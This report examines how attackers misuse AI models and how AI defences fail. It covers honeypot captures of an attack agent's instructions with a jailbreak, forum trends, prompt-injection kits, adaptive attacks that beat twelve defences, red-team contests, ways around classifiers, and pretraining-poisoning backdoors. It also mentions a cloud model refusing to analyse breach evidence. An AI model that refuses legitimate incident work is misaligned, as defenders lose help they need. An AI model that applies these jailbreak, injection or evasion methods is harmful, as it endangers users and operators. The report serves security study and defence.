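Careless hackers can still be skilled. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that sophisticated hackers in the collection used models to find unknown software flaws automatically, while novices struggled to get beyond making tools. One programmer, apparently of novice to intermediate skill, had an AI tool turn public research on a known flaw into a system for stealing passwords and keys. His list held 9,180 hosts, and he collected data from 54.

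Defenders have known about false claims of permission for years, so these attacks don't show that attackers have secret techniques. The attacks persist because honest users make the same claims. One set of instructions that Talos recovered seemed to come from a genuine bug bounty project, with a list of permitted targets and the reward for each kind of flaw, and the model was right to help. In IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*, Nick Biasini of Talos said he found it hard to see how developers could support legitimate testers and keep criminals out.

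Suppose 1,000 people tell a model they are authorised to test a system, and 20 of them are lying (the numbers are invented). Refusing everyone would keep the model from helping those 20 criminals, but it would also turn away 980 defenders, which can do harm too. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* describes a breach in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share models. The company's main cloud model refused to analyse evidence from the attack, which delayed the response.

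Asking for proof inside the conversation helps only a little, since an attacker can forge a letter or paste a link to somebody else's bounty programme. It would be better to check the claim elsewhere, for instance by having a bounty platform confirm to the developer that an account is allowed to test particular addresses. This would make lying harder, though criminals could still steal a verified tester's account. Axios reports that some of the attackers Talos studied already seemed to be using companies' compromised AI accounts.

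### The decoy that received an attacker's instructions

In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec obtained one attacker's instructions using a honeypot, a decoy system that records what attackers do to it. Its researchers had made the honeypot look like an AI model that somebody had left open to the internet.

Attackers look for strangers' models to use because running their own costs money. Using someone else's also hides their identity and spares them the risk of a ban. Security companies call this theft LLMjacking. It can be very easy, because Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own machine, doesn't require a password by default, according to Sysdig, which has recorded a similar attack.

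Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* and Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* describe what happened:

1. The attackers had a tool that could scan for targets, break into them and install software, but needed a model to plan the work.
2. The tool connected to the decoy and treated it as a working model.
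3. It sent the decoy its complete instructions, with descriptions of about 74 tools that the model could call.
4. The decoy recorded the request and ran none of the tools.

The attackers had to reveal this much because a model they have just hijacked has no information about their plans. The request has to include the goal, the rules and every tool, so an attacker can't easily hide the job from the model's owner, even if he hides his identity.

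The tools could scan the internet, attack common web software, copy databases and control a botnet (a network of hijacked machines). The instructions let the model take up to 100,000 steps without asking a person. The model was to steal passwords, install programs that generate cryptocurrency for the attackers, and look for more leaked keys and open models, so that each break-in could supply resources for the next.

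The request also included a jailbreak, in case the stolen model was a commercial one with safety training. One part described reading secret keys as normal programming work. Another had the model play a fictional character for whom refusing would be disloyal. This jailbreak is more elaborate than most of what Talos found, perhaps because the tool runs unattended and nobody is there to try another prompt if the model refuses.

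A day later, the decoy received a request from a different address to decode a hidden script. The script was for installing a cryptocurrency miner, seemingly on servers that handle video from security cameras. Symantec considered none of the techniques new, but thought that combining them in one agent made it possible for less skilled people to run a broad campaign.

The capture is strong evidence of what the attackers intended, but it doesn't show how well their tool worked. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* reports that the criminals could steal login details, though the decoy ran nothing and so could not have shown this. TechRadar also points out that Symantec doesn't say how many attackers or victims there were. The decoy logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but most of the requests were routine probing, and one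 attacker can use many addresses.

A search of public web pages finds text that attackers leave in the open for other people's agents to read. It could not have found these instructions, which the attackers sent to the decoy and meant only for their own use. The decoy could also record the order and timing of requests. It didn't depend on known phrases, because nobody had a legitimate reason to use the model, so any request to it was worth examining.

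Other teams have run similar decoys. Sysdig captured a tool that led a model through an attack one stage at a time and required each answer in a fixed format. Zenity Labs' *Bring your own agent* describes an attacker who connected OpenAI's Codex agent to a decoy in March 2026. Anyone can fake the label that identifies a program, so the researchers sent requests from a real Codex agent and checked that they had the same structure as the attacker's.

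These companies could compare the instruction sets they have captured and use capture-recapture to estimate how many such tools exist. The estimate would probably be too low, because all the decoys attract people who use whatever model they find, not attackers who recognise decoys or pay for their own servers.

### What criminals advertise and discuss

Criminal forums offer a broader view of attackers, but a less reliable one. The security company Bitsight followed thousands of posts on 16 of them from February to August 2026. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* reports these changes in how often members mentioned each topic:

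| Topic | Change in mentions |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Up by about three quarters |
| AI agents, indirect prompt injection and MCP, taken together | Up 67% |
| AI in general | Up 45% |
| Phishing | Down 8.5% |
| Criminal chatbots such as WormGPT | Down 8.7% |
| Ransomware | Down 49% |

These numbers measure attention, so the drop in the last row doesn't show that ransomware attacks halved. Bitsight's researchers think that police takedowns and a move to private channels explain part of it. The rising numbers don't show that attacks increased either, because a forum member who only posts a news article about jailbreaks adds to the count.

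The 67% rise also combines mentions of three topics. Suppose, with invented numbers, that members mentioned agents 900 times in the first month, MCP 80 times and indirect injection 20 times. If only mentions of agents rose, to 1,570, the total would still rise by 67%. The figure is therefore weak evidence that criminals are turning to injections, though they are clearly more interested in agents.

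Proofpoint, an email security company, provides better evidence of interest in injections. Tarre (2026) reports in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* that sellers on closed forums offer subscriptions, from about $150 a month, to tools that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions for AI agents. One sample was meant to make an agent send spreadsheets to the attacker, and another to make it upload information and then delete the evidence.

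Proofpoint doesn't know how consistently agents would obey, and told Cybersecurity Dive that it had not found any specific attacks with these tools. The price shows what a seller is asking, and perhaps what somebody has paid once. Renewals over several months would be more convincing evidence, since few criminals would keep paying for a tool that earned them nothing. But customers might renew even an unreliable tool, because sending an extra thousand emails costs almost nothing. Defenders could best test the tools by buying or capturing samples, running them against current agents and looking for the same documents in customers' mail.

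Sellers exaggerate what their tools can do, and security companies sometimes repeat their claims. Trellix, a security company, found a product called APEX AI on sale, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It supposedly turns a target's web address into an attack plan as good as a state group's, and a Trellix researcher said that a beginner could now get such a plan from a single prompt. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes a tool of the same name, from a seller with a different name, as an aid for card fraud, hacking and writing malware. Sophos had not validated any of the capabilities it listed. These may be two products, or one product that its sellers describe differently to attract buyers.

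Sophos also found that a forum administrator's announcement of a tool for hiding malware was nearly identical to a post on X from the day before. Another product, MONST3R-AI, is an automatic hacking tool that runs on stolen keys for commercial models. Its seller claims 1,072 findings on 199 machines, but these figures come from the seller's own control panel, and Bitsight could not verify them. A scanner "finding" can be anything from an open database to a missing setting.

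The evidence for a trade in stolen access to models is much stronger, because it doesn't depend on sellers' claims. Defenders have found stolen keys and watched attackers look for more. ETN reports, citing the security company Check Point, that one operation collected nearly 3,000 working keys and logins from more than 1,700 machines in about seven weeks. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a marketplace that sold access to more than 30 providers' models at 40% to 60% off. The researchers who found it also recorded 35,000 attack sessions on decoys between December 2025 and January 2026.

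A stolen key makes misuse harder for a model's developer to notice, because the requests come from a paying customer's account, perhaps one whose staff regularly do security work. The customer may learn about the theft only from the bill.

Forum posts also leave out people who have no reason to post. Sophos suggests that some attackers are quietly exploring what models can do. A group with a working method has reason to hide it from competitors, but people can still sell methods that don't work. The posts therefore probably overstate the average member's abilities and understate those of the best attackers. Since January 2026, Sophos has also seen more offers to hire or partner with AI specialists, including from people who usually recruit programmers and fraudsters, which suggests there is demand for these skills.

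### Attackers who need no jailbreak

In 2023, Shen and colleagues studied jailbreak prompts that people had shared publicly. This was a sensible way to learn about misuse when capable models were mostly available only through companies' chatbots. Defenders learn less from such prompts now that attackers can download capable models and remove their refusals.

Bitsight found that mentions of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, rose sharply during its study. It also found that skilled forum members in particular were moving to them. Members of Chinese- and Russian-language forums rank models by how readily they comply. Some remove a model's safety training themselves, a technique called abliteration. When someone runs an open-weight model on a rented server, its developer can't check the requests, keep logs or ban the user.

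One attacker in the Talos collection set up an agent to look for weaknesses in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. He spent a long time trying to persuade a model with safety training to help. When it kept refusing, he switched to a model without restrictions, which did the work quickly. In at least one case, the agent copied an app's database, which held data on more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallet records. The first model's developer would see a series of refusals in its logs and then nothing, just as if the attacker had given up.

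Fewer jailbreaks in a developer's logs therefore don't necessarily mean fewer attackers. Suppose a developer detects 500 people trying to jailbreak its model one year and 300 the next. Its logs would be the same whether the other 200 gave up or switched to open-weight models. If they switched, and 300 new attackers also started using those models, the total number of attackers would have risen from 500 to 800.

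The move to open models is far from complete. Jailbreaks were still the biggest AI topic on the forums Bitsight studied. CyberCartel sent work to Claude first and used Kimi only when Claude refused, which suggests it thought Claude was better. Axios reports that the hackers Talos studied mostly used closed models. That may partly reflect how Talos found them, because many of its logs came from coding tools that people use with closed models. Nobody has published a count of how many attackers use each kind.

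Defenders can sometimes see what an attacker does with an open-weight model. Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking* describes someone who started an attack by sending a Telegram message to an agent running on a DeepSeek model, one of the open-weight families that forum members discuss. Researchers captured the whole attack. He also used DeepSeek's online service to judge which new software flaws were worth exploiting, so DeepSeek could have kept logs of that part. If he had run everything on his own server, defenders would have had to rely on evidence from his targets or on his mistakes.

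An attacker who wants help for himself can use an open-weight model without having to jailbreak it. But if he wants to manipulate a company's assistant, he still has to get his instructions past the model the company uses. He has to send them in an email or put them on a web page, which gives the company at least a chance to record them.

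## How well do defences hold against attackers who adapt?

Developers usually describe a defence against jailbreaks or injections by its attack success rate, which is often close to zero. How much this number means depends on whether the attackers in the test could change their approach. An adaptive attack is one designed or revised with knowledge of the defence it must beat.

### Why a fixed list misleads

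Suppose a company collects 1,000 injections that worked last year and builds a filter that stops 990 of them. The attack success rate on this list is 1%. But an attacker whose message fails will reword it and keep trying until something works. The 1% is an average over old messages, and he needs only one new message to get through. If the company also trained the filter on this list, the filter may have learned little beyond the wording of those 1,000 messages.

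Cryptographers assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argued that most people who build defences for language models don't assume this when they test them. They reuse fixed sets of published jailbreaks and injections, or run a general-purpose attack program without adjusting it to the defence.

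AgentDojo, a popular benchmark, gives an agent simulated office and travel tasks and plants injections in the data it reads. When Nasr and colleagues ran the benchmark's fixed injection template against an undefended GPT-5 Mini, it never worked. A company could therefore test a product that did nothing on GPT-5 Mini and truthfully advertise that no attacks succeeded. Adaptive injections worked against the same undefended model in 75% of scenarios.

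In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had one language model attack another over several rounds in 21 scenarios. The attacker's first message succeeded 0–1% of the time. A test that stopped there would miss anything the attacker learned from the replies.

### Twelve defences, retested

Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, attacked twelve recent defences of four types:

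- **Prompting.** Spotlighting marks the text that the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a protective wording that a program has found by trial and error.
- **Training.** The makers of Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign trained models on examples of attacks.
- **Filtering.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate classifiers that check text going into or out of the model.
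- **Secret checks.** Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

MELON, for example, runs the agent twice. In the second run, it replaces the user's request with a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the user's request can't have caused it, so MELON treats the call as the result of an injection.

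All the attacks followed the same loop of proposing text, scoring the result, and revising the most promising versions. The team ran this loop in four ways. The first used gradients to choose which tokens to swap. The second used reinforcement learning to train a model to write attacks, rewarding it for better ones. The third kept a pool of candidate texts and had a language model produce variations on the best of them. The fourth was a contest in which people wrote the attacks.

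These are the results of the third method, adaptive search, for defences around Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Defence | Success of fixed template | Success of adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
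| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |

The success rates for adaptive search are the share of scenarios in which the search found at least one working injection within 800 tries, so the 90% for Model Armor doesn't mean that nine in ten attempts get through. But successful searches seldom needed many tries, with a median of between 13 and 46, depending on the defence.

The other defences did no better. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but adaptive search raised it to 96%. Data Sentinel missed almost no attacks in its developers' tests, but attacks using reinforcement learning got past it every time. The same method beat Circuit Breakers on every target, StruQ in every case the team tried, and RPO on 98% of targets.

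PIGuard held up best of the defences in the table, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks an agent completed from 74% to 39%. Some of its apparent strength may come from blocking too much. Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would hold up if it were tuned to a false-alarm rate that customers would accept.

These tests favoured the attacker. The search had access to each detector's confidence score for whether a text was hostile, which a criminal writing to a company's assistant normally can't see. The team also set no tight limit on computing power, because it wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how hard it would be to break. But a criminal can practise on his own copy of a detector if its maker has published it.

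Secrecy provided only a little protection. Against MELON on another model, Llama 3.3, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without information about the defence, and in 95% with the published description. The search soon produced injections that told the agent to behave well whenever its task was only to summarise, so MELON's second run looked innocent.

Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among the attacks the search produced. It tried encodings, other languages, forged system messages and actions presented as a necessary step in the user's task, all of which were already in the literature or online. So an attacker who could keep changing the wording could defeat these defences with known techniques, even if the defender had catalogued every one.

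### People against programs

More than 500 people entered the team's contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes for 40 challenges. Entrants typed an injection, watched the agent respond and tried again. They did not know whether a defence was present. Every challenge was beaten by at least one entrant.

Human entrants and the search program both attempted 29 of the scenarios. The entrants together succeeded in all 29, and the program in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because it sets hundreds of them against a single run of a program whose results vary a lot between runs. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the program beat the other two. Nasr and colleagues conclude that developers still need human testers, which seems right, but the entrants' advantage may come from having many different people as much as from human ingenuity.

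The contest results also include the share of individual submissions that worked, which the table does not show. MELON reduced the share that worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its reasoning mode on, from 11.1% to 0.4%. People still broke MELON, but they needed many more tries. A defence that fails against a determined attacker can still be worth having, because a real attacker who has to send each try to a live company might be noticed or give up.

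Other defences had mixed results. Spotlighting reduced the share of submissions that worked against Grok 4 from 10.9% to 2.7%, but the share rose from 28.8% to 43.7% against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Spotlighting probably didn't cause the increase. Different people may have attempted the versions with and without it, and some may have practised on the undefended version first.

### Public contests on agents

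The company Gray Swan has run much larger contests in attacking AI systems, with partners including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and several developers of those models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the first, in which entrants tried to make agents break their operators' rules. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up contest limited to indirect injections.

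| | March–April 2025 | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

About 3.4% of attempts succeeded in the first contest and 3.2% in the second. We can't conclude from this that agents made no progress, since the second contest used different models and tasks and was stricter. In most of its scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and then gave the user an answer that showed no sign of it. For example, one attack had to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

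Attack success rates in the second contest ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But at least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results (35%), and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Both measures are legitimate, so a developer can report whichever makes its model look better.

Dziemian and colleagues gave entrants more information than most criminals have, including the earlier conversation and the exact tool call to aim for. They therefore describe the entrants' success rates as an upper bound on what an attacker could do in a single exchange. That is reasonable given how much entrants knew, but the average entrant was not a specialist with months to spend, so a better attacker could still exceed these rates.

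### Attacks that carry over

Attacks that beat the strongest models were the most likely to work on other models. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Opus 4.5. The same pattern had appeared in the first contest.

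Attackers can gain only so much by practising offline, because an injection perfected against a weak model they've downloaded may do nothing to the best commercial models. An injection that beats the strongest model will probably work on many others, but to develop one there, attackers have to pay for access, and their practice leaves a record with the developer.

Entrants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, which probably inflated these rates. Some injections were also nearly universal. In one template, the attacker told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, and versions of this template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

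Of the old attacks, 16% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the contest, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro may be much harder to attack, but nobody had designed any of these attacks for it. Like other results from a fixed list of attacks, the 16% may understate how often attackers who adapt would succeed.

Operators also cannot rely on models becoming safer as they become more capable. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak, statistically insignificant relationship between a model's score on hard science questions and its resistance to attack. A model's family and training seemed to matter more.

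These models are now at least about a year old. Gray Swan has repeated the contest, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection, the developer that published the report, is also co-sponsoring a three-week public bounty for injections against agents in the form customers use. The bounty should provide better evidence than contests in simulated settings, because the products' real software will affect the results.

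### A hundred tries at 1%

A success rate of 1% per attempt sounds safe, but an attacker can try more than once. The chance that one attempt fails is 0.99. If attempts are independent, the chance that 100 of them all fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

At the 0.5% that entrants managed against Opus 4.5, the same calculation gives about 39%.

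Real attempts are not independent, and assuming they are can overstate or understate an attacker's chance of success. One reason is that an average can hide large differences between targets. If one of 100 agents always obeys injections and the other 99 never do, the average success rate is 1%. An attacker who picks one of these agents at random and tries 100 times still has only a 1% chance of success, whereas independent attempts would give 63%.

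Something like this happened with Opus 4.5, which faced about 12,000 attempts over 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of succeeding, about seven of the 37 scenarios (20%) should have survived. Instead, 24 did. Entrants didn't spread their efforts evenly, which explains some of the difference, but the model was probably also much weaker in some scenarios than in others.

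Attackers also repeat themselves. Sending the same text 100 times gives an attacker some extra chances, because models respond partly at random, but far fewer than trying 100 new ideas would. In Gray Swan's second contest, one person wrote all 63 successful versions of the simulation template. Counting those 63 as separate discoveries would overstate how many different weaknesses the entrants found.

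An attacker who sees why an attempt failed can improve the next one, so the hundredth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first. In the reinforcement-learning attack on Data Sentinel, almost all early attempts failed. Partway through, the attacking model found a few that partly worked and quickly refined them into one that beat the defence.

The defender can react too. If an operator notices the first ten failures and blocks the account, the other 90 attempts never happen. This is one reason David C advises watching for failed tool calls. Monitoring helps less if the attacker can practise elsewhere and send only the finished attack.

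The same issue arises when an attacker makes one attempt against each of 100 companies. If they all use the same model with similar instructions, the attack may work on nearly all of them or on none. At a 1% success rate, the expected number of victims is still one, but the worst case is far worse than the formula implies.

### How long a jailbreak takes

Another way to measure a defence is by the work needed to break it. The December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does this for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of forbidden requests to the same model. AISI has found one for every system it has tested.

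An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that got one model to answer requests about biological weapons. Doing the same with a model released six months later took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. This is progress on what may be the most heavily defended subject, but it compares only two models, and the time also depends on who the expert is.

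AISI found much less progress on other subjects, on some companies' models and on open-weight models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies said that some providers' latest models take his team about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on some systems. An attacker who wants help with fraud does not need to break the defences around biology, which may be one reason criminals can rely on the simple claims of permission that Talos found.

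Anthropic has repeatedly tested one of the stronger defences, its *Constitutional Classifiers*. These filters are trained on examples that a model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. In the first version, one classifier checked the user's prompt and another checked the answer as it appeared.

Testers found two ways around this. They scattered the pieces of a forbidden request through a long, harmless text and had the model put them together. They also got the model to answer in code words or riddles, which were hard for a classifier to interpret without the question. Anthropic's follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, from January 2026, describes a replacement called an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the prompt. A later version uses less compute by having a lightweight classifier check every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a better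 classifier.

Paid testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic counted an attack as revealing a serious weakness if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Version | Queries | Serious weaknesses | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 695,000 | 13 | Four, after 27 hours on average |
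| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | One, after 100 hours |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty programme |

The exchange classifier had about half as many serious weaknesses per query as the first version. But testers found only two, so the difference could easily be luck. At the first version's rate, they would have found about four in 226,000 queries on average, and even if queries were independent, they would find two or fewer about one time in five. The two-stage version had a similar rate to the exchange classifier over many more queries, so the improvement is probably real. But Anthropic had changed the questions and the rewards by then, and the first version was guarding a different model.

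The last row of the table needs a correction that *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives in a footnote. Expert testers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using substantial effort and automated tools. From the bounty results alone, we would have thought that version was much safer than it was.

Anthropic's final version adds a detector that monitors the model's internal activity and takes very little compute. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the system, and none found a jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions. The system refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.38% for the original. This is a strong result, but of the same kind as the bounty's. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

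A jailbreak can get past a filter and still be of limited use. Two of the attacks on the first version lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%, because the model had to work with scattered requests and disguised answers. Anthropic finds this only partly reassuring, because the difference between the two attacks suggests that somebody could develop one that lowers the model's performance less.

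### The developers' reply

Developers don't claim that any single defence will stop every attack. Gavish says that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem you can solve once and move on from, and describes how Google keeps revising several layers of defence in Workspace. Some are fixed rules, such as asking the user to confirm an action, cleaning up web addresses and restricting which tools an agent may use one after another. Staff can change these quickly when a new attack appears. Classifiers and instructions to the model take longer to update. Google also retrains Gemini to ignore planted instructions.

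Layering defences can, in principle, stop far more attacks than any single defence. Suppose three layers each let through 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three. If they all fail on the same attacks, 10% still do. An adaptive attacker looks for attacks that get past every layer, so the true figure is likely to be well above 0.1%. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked when several filters were in place. Layers that work differently, such as a classifier and a spending limit, are less likely to share a weakness.

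Google also tries to find attacks before attackers do. When it learns of a new one, it generates many variations, retrains its defences on some and tests them on others. It runs these tests across products such as Gmail and Docs, with and without each defence. Gavish reports that retraining has made attacks on Gemini less successful but gives no rates. Testing on held-out variations is better than reusing the training examples, but every variation comes from an attack Google already knew about. Google's human and automated red teams can change their approach when an attack fails, so they are a better guide to what an outsider could do.

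Other developers also use automated attackers. Gray Swan has trained one called Shade, which Dziemian and colleagues say Anthropic has used to evaluate its models, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* includes it too. A program like this can test every new version of a model before release, which a contest can't do as cheaply. But if the program is a weak attacker, its failure to break a model is weak evidence that the model is secure. In the work by Nasr and colleagues, the search attack usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 tries, but people broke the scenarios it couldn't.

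Automated attackers can also earn high scores without properly testing the defence. When Nasr and colleagues ran one against StruQ, it learned to score highly by repeating the target phrase many times, since models tend to echo repeated text. The team had to check its successful attacks by hand. A developer who relies on the automatic score could spend time fixing the wrong thing.

Limiting what an agent can do is the most promising defence, but it was not among the twelve tested. In a plan-then-execute design, the agent decides which tools to use before it reads any outside text, so a planted instruction can't add a step. Nasr and colleagues left such designs out because their attacks would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios.

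An agent that must plan its steps in advance can do fewer jobs. It can fetch an invoice and summarise it, but it can't "deal with whatever this email asks for", because it would have to read the email before it could plan. An attacker could also still falsify what the agent reads, as in agent data injection, so that a permitted step does the wrong thing. Dziemian and colleagues nevertheless recommend designs of this kind, because training alone left every model in their contest vulnerable.

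### Products that few people have tested

Adaptive tests of whole products are still rare. In *Security of Deep Research Agents*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 34 studies, from January 2023 to September 2026, of agents that read many web pages and write a report with citations. None of the studies had planted false material and followed it through a commercial product to the finished report. Developers may have run such tests privately, but outsiders can't check them.

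Only nine of the 34 studies looked at how an agent plans its research, so Luo and colleagues devised an attack on that stage. The attacker publishes pages about an invented standard for comparing products, but gives the agent no instructions. If the agent adopts the standard, it compares products in a way that favours the attacker's. In 3,520 sandbox runs, the attack made the attacker's product the top choice in 16–28% of reports. Ordinary injections that took the same effort had almost no effect.

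The attack contained no instructions, so filters that look for them had nothing to detect. A whole class of defences can become out of date this way without anyone breaking it. Luo and colleagues then proposed a defence that tracks where information comes from, but it failed when they spread the false standard over several websites. They deserve credit for publishing this, because a test with only the original attack would have made their defence look much better. The experiment doesn't show how often the attack would work on a commercial product.

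### What a paid search can find

Defenders who pay for a search for new attacks nearly always find some. Prize money came to about $2.80 per successful attack in Gray Swan's first contest and about $4.60 in its second. The true cost was higher, because Gray Swan and the developers also had to build and run the contests, and many of the successful attacks were variations on one idea. Even so, it's hard to argue that expense prevents defenders from finding weaknesses in their agents.

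But the attacks found in these contests depend on what the organisers reward. The contest run by Nasr and colleagues gave more points for shorter injections, while a criminal's can be any length. Gray Swan chose the scenarios and told entrants which action to make the AI system take. A thief would choose whichever action paid best, perhaps in a product that no contest has included. None of these tests was designed to show whether criminals already use the attacks that entrants found.

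Developers could investigate this with data they already have. Gray Swan gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models, and gave the full collection to AISI and its US counterpart. A developer could search its logs from before the contest for the templates used in those attacks. A close match in a stranger's email or web page would suggest that somebody outside the contest had found the attack first. If there were no matches, attackers might be using other methods, or might not have needed these.

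## Could attackers be using methods that nobody has detected?

Defenders learned of most known attacks because the attackers left evidence, such as a web page, a bug report or a chat log. A few methods would leave much less. An attacker who plants text in a model's training data may have deleted the original page long before the model misbehaves, and the model will pass ordinary tests in the meantime. Nobody can count undetected attacks, so we have to estimate their number from how well these methods work and how likely anyone would be to notice them.

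### From a planted page to a misbehaving model

Data poisoning through the public web would work roughly like this:

1. The attacker writes documents in which a trigger, such as an odd phrase, goes together with some behaviour. He puts them where crawlers (programs that copy web pages in bulk) will find them.
2. A crawler copies the pages, and the developer's software extracts the text and discards whatever looks like junk.
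3. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across billions of documents. Each planted document makes the chosen behaviour slightly more likely after the trigger.
4. In post-training, the developer uses selected examples to turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Few or none of these examples contain the trigger, so they may leave the planted association in place.
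5. After release, the trigger turns up in the model's input and the behaviour appears.

The developer's tests will nearly always miss this, because nobody writing them knows the trigger.

### How few documents it takes

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, often 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens of planted text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and the researchers trained the larger ones on proportionally more text.

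The team tried to make models write gibberish whenever they saw the trigger by mixing 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. For the largest model, 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data.

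Gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger, and the team chose it partly because they could measure the effect without post-training. They didn't test whether the backdoor would survive safety training. In a related experiment, a backdoor switched the model from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The team also got two existing models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and success again depended more on the number of planted examples than on their share of the data. But that attack requires access to the examples used in post-training, which outsiders seldom have.

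The experiment therefore shows that more clean data doesn't protect a model from a simple backdoor, at least up to 13 billion parameters. It doesn't show that 250 web pages could make a frontier model help with a crime. The number of pages needed may not always be constant either, since *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that sensitivity to poisoning varied with a model's size and how far its training had progressed.

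### Planting a harmful action

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a more dangerous behaviour, which was to download and run a script from the attacker's address. The attacker could change this script at any time without touching the model again. The researchers trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which they had planted, and then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer.

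They compared two triggers. One was a rare string of punctuation, which the attacker would have to put in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which would occur naturally on some companies' machines. These are the shares of prompts on which the finished agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries:

| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
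|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tests. The planted documents looked like everyday technical notes and stated the rule as fact. Documents that imitated a conversation with an assistant were much less effective, although they resemble the attack more closely.

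The file path would be the harder trigger to investigate, because the victim's own machine supplies it. The attacker sends nothing at the time of the attack, so investigators have no suspicious email or web page to find.

But 0.1% of this training data was about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. They didn't test the file path with so few documents. The two best-known results together therefore don't show that 250 documents give an attacker a 93% chance of running commands on somebody's computer.

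Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as the smaller models they tested, because every version of the attack worked better on larger models. But this extrapolates a long way from 4 billion parameters, and large developers also put their models through more post-training.

### Getting text into the training data

Anthropic, which took part in the work by Souly and colleagues, argues that an attacker's main problem has always been getting any documents into a developer's dataset, not producing enough of them.

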